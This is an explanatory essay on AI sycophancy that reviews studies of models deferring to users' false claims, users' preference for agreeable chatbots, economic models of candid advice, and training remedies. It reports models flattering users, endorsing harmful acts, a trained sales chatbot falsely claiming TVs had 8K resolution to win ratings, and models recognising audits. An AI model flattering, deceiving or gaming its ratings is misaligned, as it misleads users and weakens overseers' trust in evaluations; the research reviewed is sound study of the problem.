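Human approval may also have influenced earlier stages of training. OpenAI says the examples of ideal answers it uses before reinforcement learning come from people or from existing models. If those existing models had learned to please raters, a new model could pick up the habit by copying them. Researchers who compared the new model just before and just after its own approval stage would attribute that habit to imitation. To separate the effects of imitation and approval, they would have to know where the examples came from.

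### A user's claim as evidence

Models may also agree with users because they give too much weight to anything they read in a prompt. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue for this explanation of factual sycophancy. In-context updating means changing an answer in response to information given during a conversation. It is often useful, for example when a user supplies a recent fact the model has never seen.

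One study tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers chose multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. They kept the claim the same but varied who made it.

The models followed a claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it was the user's own belief. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer switched to the source's answer more often than to the user's. If the models' answers depended only on what would please the user, we would expect the opposite.

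Models followed a claim made without supporting evidence more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

In another test, the researchers told models either that the user would see their answers or that only a private grader would. In both cases, the researchers said that scores depended entirely on being correct. The user's mistaken belief swayed the models about equally in both cases.

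This is evidence against the idea that models deliberately agree with users to win their approval in that conversation. It is weaker evidence about the effects of approval training. If raters had rewarded agreement thousands of times, a model could have learned to trust users' claims too much, and the habit could persist when the user wasn't looking. The study only tested models that had already been trained, so it is more useful for understanding how sycophancy works than where it came from.

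Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also searched two smaller models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, for the weights that support sycophancy. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and each of these models has billions of them. They used 512 examples of sycophantic answers to find 1,000 weights that seemed especially important to the behaviour, and set them to zero.

Sycophancy fell, even on new questions and under new kinds of pressure, while general abilities such as reading and coding stayed close to normal. But the models also became less likely to accept information from experts, reference works and tools, including when it would have corrected a mistake. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same as in the original search. Repeating the original search with new examples of sycophancy gave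 an overlap of 70–85%, so the two behaviours share only some of their weights.

Models that resist users may therefore just be stubborn. In a further test, half the suggestions were correct answers to questions that the model had got wrong. The table shows how often two of the models adopted a suggestion:

| Model | From the user | From a source described as trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
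| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but it also ignored most suggestions from trustworthy sources. Its two figures differ by only 6 percentage points, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5. Telling models not to be sycophantic toward users similarly made them less responsive to other sources.

The explanation seems to apply only to factual claims. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found no consistent sign that overly positive feedback, or excessive support for users' personal and moral judgements, relied on the same weights. Training on approval could still better explain those behaviours, which are closer to what went wrong with GPT-4o.

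### What developers measure now

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and would be prepared to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if users liked the model.

Anthropic reports on sycophancy in its system cards, the documents developers publish about their tests of new models. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, it described sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also found slightly more "wet blanket" answers, which were too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

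Sonnet 5's improvement is compatible with its 78% in the experiment on users' suggestions, because Sonnet 4.6 was not in that experiment and might have scored even higher. Half the suggestions were correct, so following them was often right. But the two results show why a general statement that a model is less sycophantic is little help in predicting how it will respond to a particular kind of mistake.

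Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, says that crowd workers help improve its models by choosing the answers they prefer, among other tasks. The card's summary gives no separate score for sycophancy, but it reports a related weakness. Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to assert something false when its standing instructions called for it and the harm seemed low. Those instructions usually come from the business that deploys the model, so a model that resists its users' mistakes can still give way to another principal.

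Anthropic relies partly on an automated audit of its models' behaviour, and models increasingly show signs of recognising such tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines the company's figures for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, readings from inside the model linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, up from 35% for the earlier Mythos 5.1.

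cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or by how much. If it makes a model more careful to disagree when it should, the audit will understate how sycophantic the model is with ordinary users. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic had found only modest effects on behaviour. Its sycophancy figures from real requests for personal guidance are less exposed to this problem, because nobody had set up those conversations as tests.

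## Whether users reward agreement and are misled by it

If people preferred models that agreed with them, a developer competing for users would have a reason to leave sycophancy in place, even if approval training added nothing to it. The harm would depend on whether people believed those models. Experiments published in 2026 seem to conflict on whether people prefer agreeable chatbots and whether they believe them, mainly because the experiments compared these chatbots with different alternatives.

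### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models affirmed what users had done or planned to do. They report that the models did so 49% more often than people on average, which seems to mean percentage points. On 3,027 requests for everyday advice, people affirmed the action 39% of the time, and the paper gives the models' difference from that figure as 48, which implies a rate of about 87%.

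They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other users vote on who was in the wrong. The voters had blamed the poster in every case, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time. On statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models affirmed the act 47% of the time.

The comparison with people is less clear than it looks. The human figure for the forum posts is zero because the researchers chose only posts where the voters had blamed the poster. A sensible person who agreed with the voters on 80% of these posts would seem 20 points more sycophantic than the voters. Cheng and colleagues got similar results with other human judges, such as paid online workers. But benmtappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, points out that the people in these comparisons were strangers, and that a user's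 friends might be more sycophantic than a chatbot.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to test how agreement affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being a person in one of four disputes from the forum whom the voters had blamed but GPT-4o had supported. Each participant read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other disapproved of users' actions.

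The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, on seven-point scales, after getting agreement instead of criticism.

| Measure | Imagined disputes | Own conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.6 to +2.1 | +1.0 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.0 to −1.3 | −0.5 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.6 to +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Trust in the adviser | +0.5 to +0.7 | +0.4 |
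| Willingness to come back | +0.8 to +1.0 | +0.6 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. A warm tone made no difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Participants who thought the reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought a person wrote it, but it swayed both groups equally. Labelling advice as AI-generated may therefore do little to reduce its influence.

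People may rate agreement highly without enjoying it if they take it as a sign of good judgement, as newspaper readers do. Consistent with this, participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair.

Because the experiments had no group that received neutral advice or no advice, they can't show whether agreement made people more stubborn than they already were or criticism made them more apologetic. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, using scenarios about conflicts and 1,099 participants. After one conversation, people who used the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral one. This suggests that criticism explains part of the difference that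 Cheng and colleagues found. But Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues also report that people often took neutral answers as approval, so the two groups in their study may have had similar experiences.

### Decisions with and without a chatbot

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* includes decisions made without AI advice. Conlon and Schwardmann asked about 1,500 American adults to make ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in shares, how much of $3 to give a stranger, or how much tax an imaginary person owed. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions, they then talked to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes. For others, they talked to a version instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning, or decided without talking to a chatbot.

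The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning, and 62% of the arguments it raised were on the user's side. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions made more similar choices after talking to it. The two groups' average choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chatbot, and about 0.22 standard deviations closer with the ordinary one. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, though in most of them the change was not statistically significant.

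Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 specialists in fields such as economics, psychology and computer science, and 82% wrongly predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push the two groups further apart.

One possible explanation is that people have usually already thought of the arguments for their own side. Suppose there are five good arguments for saving more money and five for spending it. Someone who leans toward saving has thought of four for saving and only one for spending. A chatbot mentions three arguments for saving and two for spending, chosen at random. On average, 0.6 of the arguments for saving will be new, compared with 1.6 of the arguments for spending. The conversation should make this person less keen to save, even though most of it supported saving. If the chatbot instead mentions four arguments for saving and one for spending, an average of 0.8 on each side will be new,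 and the effects cancel out.

The results for the extra-sycophantic version look like that second case. It supported the user in 77% of its arguments, and people's choices ended up about as far apart as they were without a chatbot. So the extra sycophancy removed the benefit of talking to the ordinary version.

In tasks with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations, so it seems to have given them useful information. More similar choices alone wouldn't show this, because they aren't always better.

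Personal quarrels differ from these tasks in ways that could make agreement more harmful. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot usually received a fair summary of the problem, because participants began with a ready-made message that they could edit. A chatbot asked about a quarrel gets only one person's account and can't supply what the other person would say. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the sycophantic answers were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. People also have more pride at stake in a quarrel, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects on questions that involve identity or self-esteem.

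### True facts, chosen to agree

A chatbot can mislead people without saying anything false, even if they reason perfectly from what it tells them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a computer simulation with no human participants.

Their simulated user starts undecided about, say, whether vaccines are safe. In each round, the user states an opinion and the chatbot finds two facts. Vaccines are safe, and each fact has a 60% chance of supporting this. An impartial chatbot reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic but truthful one reports a fact that supports the user's opinion whenever it has found one.

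If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, the chatbot has nothing to support this only when both facts point to safety. The chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so it can back up the mistake 64% of the time. A user who thinks the chatbot picks facts at random will multiply the odds of danger by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, for every fact that points to danger, and divide them by 1.5 for every fact that points to safety. Suppose the user voices the same worry ten times. On average, 6.4 facts will support it and 3.6 will contradict it, which changes the odds from even to

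$$1.5^{\,6.4-3.6}\approx3.1$$

or a 76% probability that vaccines are dangerous. With an impartial chatbot, the average result of ten facts would lower the probability to 31%.

In the full simulation, the user's opinion changes each round as evidence comes in. Chandra and colleagues counted how often a user became at least 99% sure of the false answer within 100 rounds. A chatbot that could invent facts as well as select them caused this more often than an impartial one, even when only one in ten of its answers was sycophantic. Restricting the chatbot to true facts made this outcome rarer but didn't prevent it. When users knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, far fewer of them (under 2%) became sure of the false answer. But selected facts misled these users more easily than invented ones, probably because selection is harder to notice.

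Batista and Griffiths tested a related idea on real people in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They asked 557 participants to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4 and 6. The rule was simply that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. Participants told a chatbot their guess, and it gave them another set of numbers that was meant to fit the rule. After three rounds, the results were as follows:

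| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot was about as unhelpful as one told to confirm every guess. Of the participants who used a version told to praise their thinking, 11.8% found the rule, so flattery was probably not what held back users of the ordinary version.

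This experiment also had no group that worked without AI. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people tend to test a guess with examples that fit it, so participants working alone might have done just as badly. The results show how much an unbiased source of examples could help, but not whether the chatbot left people worse off.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, 38% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments went against the user's leaning, which may be why it was helpful there. How far a sycophantic chatbot misleads people may depend more on how much contrary evidence it still gives them than on how agreeable it sounds.

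### How much agreement people want

People may give higher ratings to a less truthful model even though they say they want truthful AI. Naveed and Fain examined this in November 2026 with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. One was the ordinary model, one was instructed to put accuracy first, and the other two were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic.

On factual questions where no user pushed back, all four versions were right 53–54% of the time. On a separate set of questions, where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, the mildly sycophantic one 45% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

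Naveed and Fain then had 200 people talk to one of the four versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. The accuracy-first version scored 3.8 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.7 for trust, compared with 4.4 and 4.3 for the ordinary model. It also scored about 0.8 points lower for respect. Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the ordinary one on any of these measures.

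The policy questions had no agreed right answers, so the accuracy-first version had little chance to show its main advantage, and people's choices don't establish that they knowingly chose inaccuracy. Its instructions may have changed its manner as well as how often it disagreed, and Naveed and Fain can't tell which change people disliked.

The accuracy-first version didn't change people's minds more often, either; they changed their stated opinion in 36–39% of discussions with each version. Their confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 4% with the ordinary one. In a second study, 198 people used the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. Users of the accuracy-first version added more words to their drafts, but the finished emails were about equally good in all four groups.

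In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 participants discussed a personal problem in short conversations with three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, without knowing which was which. When asked which one they wanted to keep talking to, 55% picked the sycophantic one, and the rest split fairly evenly between the other two. People who picked the sycophantic chatbot were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. This is better evidence that people enjoy agreement for its own sake, since someone who took agreement as a sign of good judgement should also have expected better advice.

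The next table sets these results beside those of Cheng and colleagues and of Conlon and Schwardmann.

| Study | Less agreeable chatbot | More agreeable chatbot | Which people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproves of the user's actions | Agrees about as often as commercial models | The more agreeable |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral or challenging | Sycophantic | The more agreeable |
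| Naveed and Fain | Puts accuracy first | Ordinary | The more agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary | Mildly or strongly sycophantic | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary | Extra-sycophantic | The less agreeable, slightly |

People therefore seem to like agreement up to roughly the amount that ordinary models already provide, and to gain little from more. Lee's Korean-language article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026) describes another experiment that fits this pattern. Hall and Hart had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a validating chatbot, a challenging one or an ordinary commercial one. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more but felt they learned more from the challenging one. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

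The limit may not be fixed. In these experiments, researchers made chatbots more sycophantic by adding instructions, which can produce clumsy flattery or crowd out useful content. A developer that trained a model on millions of users' reactions might find forms of agreement that people like better. Users who tried the GPT-4o update before its release, for instance, seemed to like it.

### What competition rewards

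If people's preferences do level off in this way, competition for users gives companies little reason to make models more sycophantic, but a company that makes its model much less sycophantic may lose users. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance did not increase significantly after 2024. This pattern could have arisen because companies had already found the level of sycophancy their customers like, or because they trained their models in similar ways.

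Agreement is also only one thing that attracts users. After each conversation, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task, knowing their choice had a small chance of counting. Extra sycophancy lowered the share who wanted it again by 1.5 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. It also lowered ratings of usefulness by 0.07 points out of 5 and of enjoyment by 0.03. Using the newer GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o raised the share who wanted the same chatbot again by more than 5 percentage points. A company may therefore gain more users by improving its model than by making it more flattering, at least for tasks like these.

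Participants were also keener to have AI help with complicated tasks and tasks with a right answer than with moral ones. People who use a chatbot to estimate their tax may eventually find out it was wrong and switch to another, but someone who takes a chatbot's advice not to apologise may never learn how the apology would have gone. The chatbot can therefore keep a good reputation while giving bad advice.

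Longer use doesn't seem to put people off sycophantic chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who used AI discussed a personal problem with it about every other day, and users of the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it. By the end, they were almost as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people who used the neutral version, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. The researchers found no difference in how much time the two groups spent with other people.

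Cheng and colleagues argue that market forces alone probably won't fix sycophancy, because the agreement that distorts people's judgement also makes them want to return. The evidence is strongest for personal advice, where users have the fewest chances to discover a mistake. Companies can also make sycophancy worse by training on customers' ratings. More than half of the participants who could choose a more challenging chatbot still preferred the sycophantic one, though offering one would suit people who want it. A company that made its model more candid about users' quarrels would risk losing some of those who prefer sycophancy, and much of the benefit would go to the people they had quarrelled with, who may not be its customers.

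## Changing what the adviser is judged on

Employers who want franker advice can try to change what advisers gain by agreeing, and developers who want more candid AI models can do the same. Many remedies proposed for human experts have a counterpart in AI training, though researchers have tested some much better than others.

### Waiting for the results

The most obvious remedy is to judge advice by what happens afterwards, and with human experts this works up to a point. Editors in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model become honest once readers are likely enough to learn the truth. But when the prior probability of a profit is 80%, the stock analyst still forecasts a profit every time, even though clients always see the company's results.

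Part of the trouble is that the investor uses the results to guess how good the analyst's signals are. A fixed rule for paying the analyst can avoid this. Suppose the analyst has to state a probability of a profit, and loses pay in proportion to the square of its distance from the outcome (1 for a profit, 0 for a loss). After a loss signal, the chance of a profit is 63%. Saying 63% gives an average penalty of

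$$0.63\times0.37^2+0.37\times0.63^2\approx0.23$$

while saying 90% gives about 0.30, and no other number does better than 63%. The rule fails if the analyst cares more about impressing future employers than about this payment. A developer has an advantage here, because training moves a model only toward the reward that the developer has chosen.

Developers can use such rewards wherever a program can check the answer, for example by running tests on code or a proof checker on a proof. Shapira and colleagues point out that if such a reward still favours the wrong answer, the cause is a faulty check rather than anyone's preference for agreement. Most advice is harder to check because the result comes later and depends on what the user does.

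In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to deal with this by simulating the result of the advice. They trained small language models as chatbots that advise customers. The chatbot could see the prices and features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. Another AI model played the customer, chose one product or none, and rated the chatbot.

When the customer rated the chatbot right after the conversation, training raised the ratings but made the purchases worse. One chatbot told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the three models had 8K resolution, when none did. In the other version, the customer gave a rating only after seeing an AI model's simulation of what happened after the purchase. The chatbot trained this way told the customer that none of the televisions was suitable.

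Liang and colleagues then tested the two kinds of chatbot on 200 people. A purchase scored −1 if it lacked the feature the customer needed. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8. Buying nothing scored 0.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated results |
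|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally happy with both chatbots at the time of the conversation. An adviser judged by results can play safe by recommending that the client do nothing. The second chatbot's score of 0.43 shows that it did not talk everyone out of buying, which would have given it a score of 0.

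The experiment also suggests that replacing human raters with AI ones isn't enough. Training used AI raters, and the chatbots still learned to mislead them when the ratings came too early.

The simulation can be imperfect and still be useful. Liang and colleagues argue that its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't get a better rating by raising false hopes. But the simulation does have to be informative. A simulator can look up whether a television has 8K resolution. If a user asks whether to apologise after a quarrel, the simulator has to predict how someone else will react, probably from the user's own account. If it relies on a one-sided account, the simulated result will confirm what the user already thinks.

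There is only weak evidence that rewarding a model on checkable questions will fix its behaviour on uncheckable ones. Liang and colleagues gave their models general tests of honesty without any further training. On tests of whether models make things up, the average score was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on delayed ones. On a measure of sycophancy, the rates were 68.5%, 70.0% and 66.7%. So training a model to be honest about products made it somewhat more truthful elsewhere, but hardly less sycophantic.

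### Keeping the principal's opinion out of it

A manager can also remove the temptation to agree by keeping their own opinion hidden. Prendergast's warehouse worker, whose study gave a figure of 100 staff, reported 90 after a hint that the manager thought 80. If that hint had typically been off by 30 instead of 10, the worker would have given the study nine tenths of the weight and reported 98. So even a manager who can't keep an opinion completely secret can gain a lot by making it harder to guess. The drawback is that the manager has to be less open, and as Overcoming Bias observed, many bosses want their staff to know what they think.

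Users of AI models usually state their opinions outright, but software can remove those opinions from their prompts. In *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They then rewrote each question as ten statements, five for the claim and five against. Some were plain assertions, while others began with phrases like "I believe" or "the user is convinced". They gave the resulting 440 prompts, including the original questions, to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 15 for agreement, flattery and similar faults.

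Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, while answers to statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the scale. The models were more sycophantic when the user sounded more certain, and slightly more so when the statement was in the first person.

Dubois and colleagues then compared ways of reducing the problem. The table converts their estimates into how much each one lowers the odds that an answer to a statement scores above any given level.

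| Change | Fall in the odds |
|---|---|
| Telling the model not to be sycophantic | 46% |
| Telling the model to turn the statement into a question, then answer it | 62% |
| Having a separate model write the question and pass it on | 81% |

The last method works best, perhaps because the model that answers receives only the question. In the second method, the model can still read the user's opinion. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" did less than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

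Some of the improvement may come from how the judges scored the answers, since an answer can hardly agree too much with a question that takes no side. The questions also had no correct answers, so the study doesn't show that rephrasing makes advice more accurate. And the study covered only single messages written by an AI model, whereas real users argue back.

Removing the user's opinion can also remove useful evidence, such as a doctor's view of a diagnosis. Rephrasing "I'm convinced I should stop taking my medication" as "Should people stop taking this medication?" omits information about the user's own plans. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rephrasing could change what people meant, especially on medical and mental health topics, and that some people want reassurance for good reason. Users can still try rephrasing their own questions for free. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask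 Don't Tell* summary advises them to ask whether something is true instead of saying that they believe it.

### Seeing the choice and seeing the result

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows that the effect of transparency on an expert's behavior depends on what the principal can see. In the paper, the expert makes a decision for the principal instead of only giving advice. The expert is more careful when the principal can see how the decision turned out, but may conform when the principal can see the decision itself.

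Suppose a factory owner lets a manager choose between a new supplier and the old one. Each is equally likely to be better, and production goes well only if the manager picks the better one. Half the managers are able. They always recognise when the new supplier is better, but when the old one is better they are only guessing. The other managers always guess. Managers don't know which kind they are.

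If the owner sees the manager's choice as well as how production went, and expects the manager to choose honestly, the probability that the manager is able moves from 50% to the following:

| Choice | New supplier is better | Old supplier is better |
|---|---|---|
| New supplier | 67% | 50% |
| Old supplier | 0% | 50% |

Choosing the new supplier never makes a manager look worse and sometimes makes them look much better, so every manager chooses it, including those whose evidence favours the old one. They are right half the time, and the owner learns nothing about which managers are able.

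If the owner sees only whether production went well, the probability that the manager is able rises to 60% after a good result and falls to 33% after a bad one. (Prat gives 40% for the latter, but then the average, weighted by how likely each result is, isn't the original 50%.) The manager does best by being right and therefore follows the evidence. The choice is now correct five times in eight, and the owner also learns something about the manager.

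The harm arises because able managers are better than others mainly at recognising one of the two answers. If they were also right at least 75% of the time when the old supplier was better, they could be honest even with the owner watching. In Prat's model, disclosure does no harm when signals are equally accurate about both answers, as they are for the stock analyst, and strong enough to affect the decision. Disclosure then helps the owner identify good managers.

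An owner may find it hard to keep a promise not to look at what the manager chose, because once the choice is made, the owner always gains by finding out what it was. Prat shows that this temptation is greatest when the promise is most valuable.

Results are often slow to appear, and until they do, only the fear of failure discourages a manager from conforming. Prat therefore concludes that the public should not learn of a decision before its consequences are visible. He notes that Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, doesn't release documents about a public decision until the government has carried it out. He also cites a finding that American pension funds, whose clients discuss strategy with the managers, earned less than mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at returns. That fits the theory, but the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

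The theory is harder to apply to advice, because a principal can't act on advice without hearing it. But the principal can keep the advice from outsiders who might later hire or promote the adviser. An AI developer could go further and reward a model for results alone, without showing the rater its answer. Liang and colleagues didn't test this, since their raters knew both the conversation and its outcome.

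### The Federal Reserve's tapes

The best evidence on disclosure comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Its staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members thought the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under political pressure, chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that the staff had kept transcripts all along. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them, with a five-year delay for new meetings. Greenspan had told Congress that publication would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

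In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) used the transcripts of 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997 to compare discussions before and after the change. They found that members became less likely to disagree with Greenspan's proposals. Hansen, McMahon and Prat cite an experiment by Fehrler and Hughes (2018) as further evidence that transparency makes committee members conform.

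Comparing disagreement before and after 1993 can mislead because the economy also changed, and members may have disagreed less simply because they had less to argue about. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) therefore compares newer members with experienced ones at the same meetings. Publication should affect newer members more because they have more of a reputation still to earn.

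It led newer members to use more numbers and cover more topics in the first part of each meeting, when members describe the state of the economy. Members can prepare for this part, and Hansen and colleagues take the change as a sign that the newer ones did more work. In the second part, when the committee debates what to do, newer members interrupted less, kept to a narrower range of topics and used less language of dissent.

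To compare the benefit with the harm, Hansen and colleagues measured how far each member's choice of topics influenced what colleagues later discussed. Newer members became more influential after 1993, especially with Greenspan. The researchers conclude that the extra preparation mattered at least as much as the conformity. This evidence is indirect, because a member can influence what others discuss without improving the decision.

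Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to estimate how often members recommended the right policy. They fitted a model to the committee's discussions from 1970 to 2008 to work out what members would have said under each rule. Transparency improved recommendations overall, though it made them worse in booms and better in recessions.

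In their model, outside scrutiny helps mainly because members who generally prefer low or high interest rates suppress those preferences to look competent and unbiased. In Morris's theory, the wish to look unbiased led a loyal analyst to withhold good evidence. Here the members had real biases, and the wish to hide them seems to have done more good than harm. The result relies on many assumptions, though, because nobody can directly observe which interest rate would have been right.

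Iaryczower and colleagues also find that the two groups on the committee reacted differently, with conformity increasing among the governors, who sit on the board in Washington, and falling among the presidents of the regional banks. Formal votes show a similar pattern. According to Calomiris (2020), the presidents cast 241 dissenting votes and the governors 208 between 1957 and 2013, but only four of the 76 dissents after 1993 came from governors. Calomiris says that members now settle embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. If so, some of the frank discussion no longer appears in the transcripts, and the fall in recorded dissent overstates how much members have come to agree.

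The five-year delay is close to what Prat's theory supports, since outsiders read the debate only after seeing how the economy performed. Newer members still grew more cautious. Perhaps five years is too short to settle who was right about an interest rate.

### Conferring or answering separately

A principal who distrusts one expert can ask several. Rival newspapers helped readers by checking each other's stories, but a second stock analyst with an 80% prior would just forecast a profit too. Catonini, Kurbatov and Stepanov (2019), in *Independent versus Collective Expertise*, ask whether it would help to let two experts talk privately and then give a joint answer.

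Suppose each analyst's signals are right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. If both have loss signals and tell each other, the chance of a profit falls to

$$\frac{0.8\times0.3^2}{0.8\times0.3^2+0.2\times0.7^2}\approx0.42$$

Neither would have dared to forecast a loss alone, but together they have enough evidence to do so. If their signals differ, the two cancel out, the chance of a profit is back to 80%, and they forecast a profit. They never admit that they disagreed, because that would tell the investor that one of them was wrong, whatever the company's results.

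The investor therefore learns only whether both analysts saw a loss coming. When the prior is high, this is much better than two useless forecasts. When it is lower, each analyst would have been honest alone, and conferring hides their disagreements. The table shows what an investor who gains $25,000 after a profit and loses $75,000 after a loss would earn on average per company.

| Prior chance of a profit | Analysts answer separately | Analysts confer first |
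|---|---|---|
| 60% | $4,650 | $0 |
| 80% | $5,000 | $10,550 |

At the 60% prior, this investor should buy only if both analysts have profit signals. After conferring, the analysts may answer "profit" even if their signals conflict, so that answer implies only a 73% chance of a profit and the investor never buys. An investor whose possible gain and loss were equal would buy whether their signals agreed on a profit or conflicted, and so would lose nothing by letting them talk. Catonini and colleagues find more generally that separate answers are better when the principal has a good safe option, because the principal then needs to know how likely the more probable answer is to be right.

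With these numbers, a joint answer from two analysts stops being informative when the prior is above about 81%. Adding experts helps if they confer, because a large group with matching signals can outweigh even a strong prior. If they answer separately, a prior that is too high for one of them to be honest is too high for all of them, so the principal learns nothing more by adding experts.

The result depends on the experts being honest with each other. In the model they have no reason to be dishonest, since they are equally able and share the credit or blame for their joint answer. Rivals for a promotion might be less open. The result also depends on the experts talking in private. If equally able experts speak publicly one after another, the principal never does better than with separate answers, and may do worse because later experts follow earlier ones.

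Catonini and colleagues report no experiments with people or AI models. Their formula assumes independent errors, but two copies of the same AI model would often make the same mistake, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence than the formula implies.

### Taking agreement out of the reward

If raters favour agreement, a developer can subtract something from the reward whenever a model agrees with a user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops approval training from making this kind of agreement more common. As before, let $r$ be an answer's score and $\lambda$ the weight that holds the model close to its original behaviour. The penalty is

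$$c=\max\left\{0,\;\lambda\ln\frac{\text{average of } e^{r/\lambda}\text{ among agreeing answers}}{\text{average of } e^{r/\lambda}\text{ among correcting answers}}\right\}$$

In the example where raters preferred agreement 55% of the time, every agreeing answer scored 0.2 more than every correction. The formula gives a penalty of exactly 0.2, so the model keeps agreeing 50% of the time instead of 88%.

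The penalty can differ from the gap between the average scores. In the earlier example with one tactful, high-scoring correction in ten, the averages differ by 0.8, but with $\lambda=1$ the penalty is only 0.51. Subtracting 0.8 would reduce agreement to 43%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among models that agree no more than the original did, theirs is the closest to the one ordinary training would have produced. It should therefore keep as much as possible of everything else raters taught it.

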